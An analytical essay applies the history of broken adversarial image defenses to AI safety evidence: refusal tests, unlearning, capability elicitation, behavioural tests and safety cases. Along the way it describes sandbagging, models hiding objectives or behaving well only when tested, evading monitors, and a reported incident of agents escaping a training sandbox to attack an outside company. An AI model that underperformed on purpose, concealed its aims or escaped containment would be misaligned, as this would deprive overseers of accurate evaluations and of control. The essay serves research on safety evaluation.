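
A designer may reasonably claim protection only against attackers with limited resources. The designer then needs to state the limit, such as 50 attempts, and test the defense against an attacker who adapts to it within that limit. Even if attackers are usually unsophisticated, testing with old prompts isn't enough, because a competent attacker with 50 attempts may still do much better than a fixed list.

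The number of attempts against one person can also understate the danger, because an attacker who plants text on a popular page makes one attempt against every agent that visits. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 4.7% chance of obeying the text, about 470 will obey it.

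## Which kinds of AI safety evidence does the precedent reach?

The precedent applies most directly to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it has permanently lost dangerous knowledge. It applies in part to tests of dangerous capabilities and of a model's conduct, and only occasionally to findings about a model's inner workings. It hardly applies to claims about how a model usually behaves when nobody is trying to make it fail.

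### The argument by analogy

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented his own field as a warning to researchers working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A developer can easily make a model that looks aligned because it refuses openly harmful requests, but it still answers when people reword them. Image classifiers had looked just as good on ordinary pictures. By his count, researchers then wrote over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. He told the alignment researchers that they had a harder problem and maybe less time.

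Carlini didn't lay out a formal argument, but his warning comes to something like this:

1. When an image defense passed a test with a fixed set of attacks, the pass was little evidence that the defense was robust.
2. The reasons for this lay in the kind of claim, the presence of an attacker and the way designers tested, and they had little to do with images.
3. Some kinds of AI safety evidence share those features.
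4. So for those kinds, a pass is little evidence of safety until someone who knows how the system works has tried hard to make it fail.

The evidence for the first premise is the record of broken defenses. The second premise is more doubtful, because an analogy fails if the two cases share only irrelevant features. Nasr and colleagues gave it some support by breaking twelve language-model defenses, which showed that the same kind of testing had failed on text too.

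*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a general reason for the third premise. Most AI research shows that a system can do something and reports how well it does on average, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something and limit the worst outcome. But Navaie treats these as separate differences, and a study may have one without the other. For example, a researcher can set out to rule out a hazard and still report only an average. So the third premise has to be checked for each kind of evidence.

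### Four conditions for distrust

Four conditions made it reasonable to distrust tests of image defenses. For each condition, the same field has a case where it was missing and the results held up much better.

- **The claim was that no failure exists.** Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the designer has to show that no attack works. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is only an average, and the breaks left those figures standing.
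- **Something searched for failures.** An attacker follows the gradient to the few altered pictures that fool the model. Random noise of the same size did much less harm.
- **Designers fixed the test before that search.** They mostly used attacks that other people had tuned on older models. Mądry's team ran a strong attack against the finished model itself, and its figure held up.
- **A system could pass without having the property.** A model with masked gradients stopped the attack and kept its adversarial examples. A certified defense can't, barring a bug in its code.

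Distrust is most justified where all four conditions hold. If nothing searches for failures, a fixed test may be a fair sample of what will happen in use. If a system can't pass a test without having the property, passing shows that it has the property, even if the other conditions hold.

The search doesn't need a malicious person. Developers often train a language model to raise the score that a second network, the reward model, gives its answers. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training will tend to find them, much as PGD finds pictures that a classifier gets wrong. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sorts approaches to alignment by how easily the main system could exploit a helper of this kind and how much it would gain by doing so. It rates training against a learned reward as high risk and imitating human examples as low to medium. The table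 labels these ratings as subjective, but they show that a safety method can meet the second condition with no outsider involved.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table applies the conditions to five kinds of evidence. The entries are judgements about how people commonly use each kind, and more careful testing could change some of them.

| Kind of evidence | Is the claim that no failure exists? | Does anything search for failures? | Do testers fix the test first? | Can a system pass without the property? |
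|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests | Yes, if the claim is that users can't get forbidden help | Yes, users who want that help | Often | Yes, by refusing only familiar wordings |
| Unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, anyone who holds the weights | Often | Yes, by suppressing answers and keeping the knowledge |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, when the result is "the model can't" | Yes, users after release | Partly, since testers can adapt their effort | Yes, if testers try too little or the model holds back |
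| Behavioural alignment tests | Yes for "no hidden aims", no for average conduct | Sometimes, through training or the model itself | Usually | Yes, by behaving well only when tested |
| Interpretability findings | Usually not | Only if training or an attacker works against the finding | Varies | Yes, if the method misses part of what the model does |

There is a little evidence on how often safety researchers test adversarially. Navaie scored ten alignment papers, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. He scored them alone, and ten papers is a very small sample, but the upper end of his confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks is still only 28%.

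#### Refusal tests

A refusal test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. If developers read the score as proof that users can't get harmful help, all four conditions hold, and the lesson from image defenses applies almost unchanged.

A stronger attack would not correct every error in these tests, though. Many developers put filters, or guardrails, around a model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail are due to it. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests on its own and 95 with a guardrail, the guardrail has added five refusals, but a test of only the protected system credits it with all 95. Research on adversarial examples focuses on whether the attack was strong enough, but even a perfect attack would not correct this misattribution.

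#### Unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after training. The term once meant removing the influence of a single training example, and exact methods for that exist. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping ordinary biology. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this goal is much harder to define, and that a model may still hold a fact in its weights even if it can't produce it in a test.

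Developers who publish a model's weights also want the model to resist fine-tuning, which is further training that could bring back the dangerous behaviour. An attacker with the weights can change the model as well as the input. Testing an image classifier against such an attacker would be pointless, since anyone could retrain the classifier to be wrong.

Early results on defenses for open-weight models look similar to those on defenses against adversarial examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that safeguards against fine-tuning remain vulnerable to simpler attacks if the harmful knowledge is still in the model. A designer who tested only against fine-tuning would miss this. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering and reports that current defenses largely failed. It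 also reports that earlier studies used different attacks, threat models and measures.

A future success on TamperBench would be less informative than these failures, because designers can tune their defenses to its nine fixed attacks.

#### Behavioural alignment tests

Behavioural tests put a model in staged situations and check whether it lies, breaks rules or works against the people using it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They call a claim "fragile" when the evidence can't support it, but note that a fragile claim may still be true.

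If a misaligned model could hide perfectly during tests, the problem would be worse than with image defenses. A better attack could find the adversarial examples that a masked gradient had concealed, but no amount of observation would distinguish the misaligned model from a safe one if their records were identical. A model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use, however, will sometimes misbehave during a test, so a long run of good behaviour is some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such a model would make this mistake, which nobody knows.

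Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by the evidence that can support them. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has some capability and to set bounds on bias and robustness, but insufficient to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives. They are too generous about robustness, because image researchers spent years publishing badly wrong robustness figures based on behavioural tests. Such tests can set bounds on robustness only if they include adaptive attacks.

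Ordinary development can also weaken these tests without deception. If developers adjust a model's training until it passes, they select for passing, whether or not the model is safe. Designers of image defenses selected in the same way when they kept the version that scored best.

#### Interpretability findings

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes internally. Most of their findings are positive, for example that some part of a network tracks a certain concept. These findings can be wrong, but they aren't claims that no failure exists, so the precedent doesn't apply to them.

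The precedent reaches the claim that a search of a model's internals found no sign of deception. There may be nothing to find, or the method may have missed it, much as when an attacker finds no adversarial example. Seth and Sankarapu give a reason to expect misses. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They consider evidence from a model's internals necessary but not yet sufficient for claims about hidden objectives. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did markedly better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team with less access, which is evidence that the tools can find such objectives when they exist.

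A monitor that watches a model's reasoning or internal activations is in the same position as the detectors that image researchers tried against adversarial examples. A good score on a fixed set of cases is therefore weak evidence that the monitor will catch a person or model trying to evade it.

### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to draw the ability out, which evaluators call elicitation. Poor instructions, missing tools or too few attempts can make a capable model look incapable. If the scoring is right, these failures can only make measured capability too low, just as a weak attack can only make measured robust accuracy too high. Both errors make the model look safer than it is.

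Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a failed attempt is worth. Suppose that testers make n independent attempts to draw out a harmful behaviour, and all of them fail. The weight of that result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

where q₁ is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the chance if it is acceptably safe. Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A value near 1 means that the testers have learned almost nothing.

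Suppose a model either has a capability or lacks it, so that q₀ is zero, and the prior odds are even. If a careless attempt would draw out the capability 10% of the time, then Λ₀ is 0.9, and one failure lowers the probability of the capability from 50% to about 47%. If a skilled attempt would succeed 90% of the time, Λ₀ is 0.1 and the probability drops to about 9%. Both testers would report that the model failed the task. Repeating the careless attempt helps less than the formula suggests, because attempts that share a flaw aren't independent.

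A high success rate isn't enough either. Kaur points out that a procedure which succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous and safe models alike has a Λ₀ of exactly 1, so its failure is no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. For capability tests, the corresponding mistake would be to give the model so much help that the helper does the dangerous part.

The model itself may also hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared models, some of which hid their abilities, and a team of testers tried to identify those models. In the first phase, the testers used methods that included reading transcripts and trying to draw out better performance, but they misclassified all but one of the models. The right answers were known because the first team could give a sandbagging model a password and measure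 its real abilities. The exercise could therefore show whether the testers' methods worked, just as the deliberately broken classifiers that Carlini and his co-authors recommended can show whether an attack works.

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how this affects the evidence that companies publish. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It said this would require both stealth on a par with the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it lacked these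 abilities in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and said the gaps reflect the state of the field. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the document to decide on a release. Their finding doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the abilities.

Capability testers are better placed than image researchers were in one respect, because the developer controls the model and can give them full access, good tools and time. But a company that hopes to release a model may have little incentive to find a reason to hold it back, just as designers who had spent six months on a defense had little incentive to break it.

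### When nobody is attacking

Many safety claims are about typical behaviour. For example, a hospital might want to know how often a chatbot gives patients a wrong dose. A fixed test can be good evidence of this if its questions resemble the ones patients ask, because patients aren't trying to get a wrong answer.

Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's formula, the better model is about 14 times as likely to get through a benchmark of 520 prompts without a harmful answer. A clean result on a fixed benchmark of ordinary size can therefore be strong evidence that the model tested is the better one.

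The same benchmark is nearly useless for rarer failures. If the worse model fails 0.1% of the time and the better one 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the better model. At 0.01% and 0.005%, it is about 1.03 times as likely. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the better model if the worse one fails less often than about once in 70,000 answers. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent and typical of real use, but an attacker's prompts are not typical.

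Carlini answers the objection that most users aren't attackers by arguing that if an attacker tries to cause a failure and can't, it won't happen by accident either. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he gives the example of a model discovering by chance how to deceive its user, which is unlikely if someone has tried to make it do this and failed.

The reply works in only one direction, because a model that survives a thorough search is safe from accidents too, but a model that fails one may still be fine in ordinary use. An ordinary image classifier has almost no robust accuracy, but its users can rely on its accuracy on unaltered pictures as long as nobody tampers with the inputs. Someone who demanded worst-case evidence for every claim would discard much sound evidence about average performance.

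Carlini's reply also covers only accidents that the attacker could have caused. A search over pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't show how fog will affect a self-driving car's camera. The reply assumes that the search was good, but researchers repeatedly got such searches wrong when they tested image defenses.

It is strongest for rare and severe failures, which a deliberate search may find and a benchmark of practical size almost certainly won't.

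### Harder or easier than images?

Carlini thought that the differences between the two fields mostly made the alignment researchers' task harder. An image classifier should give an altered image its original label, and a program can check whether it does. He said he didn't know how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Without such a function, no one can run an automatic search like the one PGD performs on images. He considered it significant that image researchers had that search, which people looking for bugs in ordinary software would envy, and still published defenses that didn't work.

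Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr make the same case at length, arguing that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The attacker has no natural bound, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. Language models have no certified defenses like those for images. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and such judges make mistakes. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does could get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Companies also change their models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

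The analogy is weaker for language models because attacks on them have no formal measure of success. With images, anyone could check the size of the change and the wrong label, so a break was hard to dispute. Rando and his colleagues report that many judges of language model attacks count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Reported breaks may therefore be exaggerated, just as reported defenses may. Prompt injection is an exception, because a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

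The position paper also takes up four opposing views.

One objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers chose to face real attackers instead of studying a simplified problem, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length. The team replies that researchers who can't solve a small, well-defined problem have little hope of solving a large, vague one. That seems right for anyone trying to make a model itself resist every input. It is less convincing for systems such as CaMeL, which avoid the problem by limiting what a fooled model can do. Carlini similarly advised the alignment researchers to choose problems that don't include adversarial examples as a special case.

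Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat, whereas a model should never explain how to build explosives, in any context. The team replies that a model can convey the same knowledge in many forms, including pieces that each look harmless. The team also compares some newer defenses, which detect or block certain patterns inside the model, to the detectors that Carlini and Wagner got past.

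The third view is that several layers of filters, along with some secrecy about how they work, may make failures rare enough. The team accepts that this approach has clearly protected users, but objects that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent safety is real.

Many people point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The team thinks this may well be true on average, but says that most models still produce harmful answers under attack and that worst-case security has barely improved. These claims can both be true. The average improvement should count as real progress against casual misuse, but it should carry little weight for someone concerned about a single determined attacker.

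After Carlini's talk, the host relayed Adam Gleave's question about whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be. An attacker can adjust an image along a huge number of continuous dimensions, whereas a prompt may have a thousand words, each from a list of perhaps 100,000. A thousand words can form about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ altered versions in which each color value changes by at most 8 out of 255. But nobody can check 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, and real attackers aren't limited to a thousand words.

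Carlini's larger worry was about testing. He said that he could find out in two days whether an image defense works, and that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. If he is right, people would have reason to doubt any particular claim to have defended a language model, even if language models turn out to be easier to defend than image models.

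## What should a safety argument do when one kind of its evidence has been broken?

The developer should withdraw the broken claim, discount other claims that rest on the same kind of test, and give new claims no weight until independent people who know how the system works have attacked it. Rejecting a whole mechanism makes sense only when someone has shown why it fails.

### How a safety case hangs together

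A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. AI developers have begun to use it.

A safety argument is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an imaginary AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. This rests on three others: that only one route to harm matters, that the safeguards keep the risk on that route low enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The second of these rests on smaller claims, such as that the red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) is better at it than the amateurs it stands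 in for.

If the evidence about the red team turns out to be bad, every claim above it in the tree loses support. The claim that only one route matters doesn't depend on the red team, so the tree alone gives no reason to doubt it. It is harder to decide whether to trust claims on other branches less because they resemble the broken one.

When evidence is broken, a developer sometimes needs a different kind of argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, which argues that a model can't do the dangerous thing, from a case that relies on safeguards. If an outsider draws out an ability that the developer's tests missed, the developer has to argue from safeguards instead, because a better score on the same tests won't make the inability case sound again.

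### One break, four responses

Suppose a developer protects a chatbot with a filter, a second model that reads each request and blocks harmful ones. The developer reports that the filter blocks 990 of a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests, or 99%. An outside red team studies the filter for a week and finds a way of rewording requests that gets 600 of the 1,000 past it. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

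The same safety case contains two more claims. The first is that the chatbot itself refuses 95% of the same fixed set with the filter switched off. The second is about a coding agent the developer also sells, which is watched by a monitor of the same design as the filter. Outsiders who knew how the monitor worked attacked it for a month, and it caught 70% of their attempts.

After the break, the developer retrains the filter on the red team's rewordings. The repaired filter blocks 99% of the original set and all 600 of the rewordings that got through. The four possible responses treat these claims differently:

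| Claim | Withdraw only the broken claim | Reject the mechanism | Discount the test | Require an independent adaptive test of new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks 99% | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| The chatbot refuses 95% | Stands | Stands | Counts for little | Stands, because it is an old claim |
| The monitor catches 70% under attack | Stands | Rejected | Stands | Stands |
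| The repaired filter blocks 99% | Accepted | Rejected | Counts for little | Doesn't count yet |

Withdrawing only the broken claim is too lenient. It lets the developer swap in the repaired filter, whose evidence is exactly as weak as the evidence that just failed. It also leaves a misleading estimate in place. Before the break, the developer might have multiplied the 1% of harmful requests that pass the filter by the 5% that the chatbot answers, and concluded that one in 2,000 succeeds. Correcting the filter's figure to 60% raises the estimate to 3%. But the 5% also comes from the fixed set, and the rewording that got past the filter may work on the chatbot too. If it always does, 60% of requests succeed. Nobody will know the true rate between 3% and 60% until someone sends the reworded requests through the whole system, which would take the red team perhaps an afternoon.

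Rejecting the mechanism is both too harsh and too lenient, because it discards the claim about the monitor, the only one already backed by a good test, and keeps the claim about the refusal rate, which has no good test behind it.

Discounting the test gets both of these right. The 99% result still means that people who paste in well-known harmful requests will usually fail. But the figure describes those 1,000 requests as worded, and it doesn't support the original claim that users can't get harmful help.

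Requiring a new test affects only future evidence, so it works best together with discounting the old test. Otherwise the refusal rate that was never tested against attackers keeps its weight in the argument. Suppose outsiders attack the repaired filter for two weeks and it still blocks 75% of the requests. The developer may then claim that a skilled team with full knowledge got a quarter of the requests through in two weeks. That result is less flattering than 99%, but it measures how well the filter holds up against an attacker.

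### Which response the image record favors

Before choosing a response, a developer should check that the break is real, because at least two published attacks on image defenses were faulty at first. The red team should share the inputs that worked so that the developer can run them through the real system.

The most important question is whether other evidence of the same kind shares the cause of the failure. Some image defenses failed for reasons specific to them, such as the pair of functions that made one network's gradients unstable. In such cases, withdrawing the claim is enough as far as the mechanism is concerned. Rejecting a mechanism requires an explanation of why it fails that is as good as the one for masked gradients, which let researchers predict that k-Winners-Take-All would fail. Knowing that a defense uses randomness does not explain why it would fail.

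For the hypothetical developer, the shared mechanism would be something like "a model decides whether a text is harmful". Many of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr's team broke relied on a model to spot or resist the attack, which is a good reason to attack the monitor early. Those failures don't prove that every monitor fails, and the month-long test is better evidence about this one.

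Repeated breaks cast doubt on a whole kind of evidence only if the broken defenses differ in other respects. Five breaks of nearly identical filters might all come from one flaw the filters share. The thirteen defenses broken in 2020 had little in common except that their designers' tests had missed a successful attack, which suggests the testing was at fault. Repeated breaks are also more informative when the attackers worked independently, as the two teams that broke PixelDefend did.

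Most of the teams behind the thirteen broken defenses had tried adaptive attacks on their own work, which is the main reason to ask for independent testers. The main argument against requiring them in every case is that Mądry's team got a nearly accurate result when it tested its own adversarial training.

How far a break should reduce trust in related evidence depends partly on how much effort it took. Carlini broke the first version of Sabre by changing one line of code. When a break takes so little work, the original test missed something easy, and other tests by the same people deserve a second look. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All took much more computation, at two million samples per picture. If a safety case claims that a defense resists every attack within a bound, either kind of break disproves it. If it claims only that the defense resists attackers with limited time and money,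 it should measure how much effort a break takes.

### Claiming a cost instead of invulnerability

Safety arguments have a theoretical reason to stop claiming that a language model can't be made to misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a result that if a model has any chance of some behavior, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer but doesn't remove it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The guide adds that testing is still worthwhile, because closing off the easier attacks can leave only those that would-be attackers are unable or unwilling to carry out.

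Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are a simple example of this kind of claim. They give the success rate of prompt injections after one, ten and a hundred attempts, so a reader can pick the figure that matches the attacker they worry about.

Clymer's team go further and turn the cost of an attack into an estimate of risk. Their imaginary developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
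2. Each member of the red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many they get through as the hours add up, and grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. Red teamers keep their accounts when they would have lost them, but the developer adds time to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account.
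4. The developer combines the results into one curve, which gives the time needed to get any number of requests answered.

The yearly risk is then

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it, and f_T describes how long people are willing to spend. The quantity of interest, which they call uplift, is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant. This looks like a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for it.)

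Safeguards enter by stretching the time axis:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. The safeguards add E(r) days of looking for ways around them, and the person is then only as likely to succeed as they would have been after r/Q days without safeguards. At ten requests a day, 200 requests take 20 days. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 40, the same chance of success takes 60 days instead of 20.

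In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty people a year try to cause some harm. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up has none.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 4% | 0.08 |
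| The same, after a break cuts the evasion time from 40 days to 10 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.98 successes a year to 0.06, and the break raises it to 0.58. If the developer's limit was 0.10, the assistant is now too dangerous to offer unchanged. In this kind of argument, a break changes a number, and everyone can see whether the new number is still acceptable. If the developer had instead claimed that the safeguards could not be broken, that claim would now be false, and the developer and its critics would have to argue about how much that mattered.

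The developer also has to notice the change. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working for as long as the assistant is on sale, and let it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real user might. If the estimated risk is heading over the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example settings, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, because the people misusing the assistant still had weeks of work to do. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary. Their method fails for harms that take only a few requests, which they leave as an open problem.

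Like measured robust accuracy, a measured cost can only fall as attackers improve, so a weak red team makes the safeguards look harder to beat than they are. Clymer's team guard against this by hiring people who have a record of evading safeguards and own no shares in the company, and by paying them large sums for success. The developer also may not train on the red team's requests, except through the routine patching that real users face. Designers of image defenses had none of these incentives.

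The example is weaker where it relies on expert opinion. "Expert assessment" supports six of the claims in the tree, including that the test requests are representative and that the assumptions behind the uplift model are cautious. If someone showed that these experts judge such claims badly, all six would lose support at once, and no red team could replace that support. Clymer and his co-authors call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

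### What institutions ask for

NIST's voluntary guide (Vassilev and colleagues) gives much the same account of the image defenses as the people who broke them, and advises designers to use adaptive attacks. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as classes of defense that have held up. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove properties of a network, but still struggles with large networks. The guide treats detectors more skeptically, citing Tramèr's proof about them. Its case against detectors therefore rests on a proof, while its case against testing without adaptive attacks rests on that method's record.

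The guide asks the people who propose a defense to try to break it, but the record of broken image defenses would justify a stricter rule about who does the attacking. The guide also acknowledges that this work is slow and difficult, that the resulting evaluations are often less rigorous, and that many defenses look powerful until someone tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen.

For prompt injection, Vassilev's team suggest that designers of applications assume some attacks will succeed, and restrict what a fooled model can reach.

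The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. As Clymer's team apply them, a developer sets a threat model by stating which attacker and which harm the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, collects evidence of how well they work, keeps testing after release, and combines the results into an argument.

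AISI doesn't plan to force developers to do any of this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards, and warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to write safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the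 release of models.

One of OpenAI's guidelines is close to an adaptive test. OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model trains, with versions of the model saved during the run, so the attacker is the same system that the sandbox has to contain. A model could try less hard if it recognized the exercise, so it matters that OpenAI also asks developers to track how often models notice they are being tested and to set levels at which work must stop.

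OpenAI kept using sandboxes after its agents got out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. The company rebuilt its sandboxes, cut off live internet access during training, extended monitoring to all internal uses in which models have tools, and now has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

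OpenAI withdrew the claim that the sandbox was sufficient and kept the sandbox as one layer among several, which seems the right response to this break. The testing is still mostly in-house, though. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the decisions, but neither is an outside attacker.

### What too much distrust costs

A developer who treats every broken safeguard as worthless will remove safeguards that still help. In the table of expected successes, the broken safeguards still reduce the number from 1.00 to 0.60. They are no longer enough, but without them expected successes would be two-thirds higher.

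Real attackers are often unsophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimization methods that researchers study. A filter that would fail against PGD can still be useful against such attackers. The evidence is a little one-sided, because it comes only from pages that the detector already found suspicious, and better attacks may have gone unflagged.

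Partial layers protect less when they miss the same attacks. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent. But if all three miss the same 10%, perhaps because one rewording gets past them all, the second and third filters add nothing. So a developer who keeps a broken layer should have outsiders attack the layers together.

Overly cautious estimates also cause trouble. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. In their model the errors multiply. If a developer, to be safe, triples the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success and the share of people who persist, the estimated risk is 81 times too high, and a safe assistant may look unacceptable. After a few such alarms, managers may start to ignore the estimates.

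The effect on honesty may be worse. A developer may think that a serious red team would probably break its filter. If critics reject the whole safety case after any break but accept a 99% score on a fixed test set, the developer does better by never hiring the red team. It may also stop publishing the tests it does run. This is a prediction from incentives, but something similar happened with image defenses, where designers who broke their own work had a result that conferences rarely accepted.

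The remedy is to distrust untested claims more than claims that have partly failed. A developer who reports that outsiders got a quarter of the requests past its defense in two weeks should get more credit than one who reports blocking 99% of a fixed list, and much more than one who reports nothing. Requiring an independent adaptive test before any new claim counts would achieve this, as long as readers give credit for a mediocre result.

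Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks too little distrust is the greater danger. His *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) criticizes proposals that would require a company to halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the cases will rest on unprincipled judgements. Under commercial pressure, he argues, the auditors will approve them, and companies will continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

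A claim about attack cost answers part of this, because an auditor can check whether outsiders attacked the system, for how long and with what result. This works only for misuse, where people can play the attacker. For a model that might be hiding its aims, auditors would still have to rely on judgement. None of this addresses Westover's other main objection, since a company can lose dangerous research to thieves without ever releasing a model.
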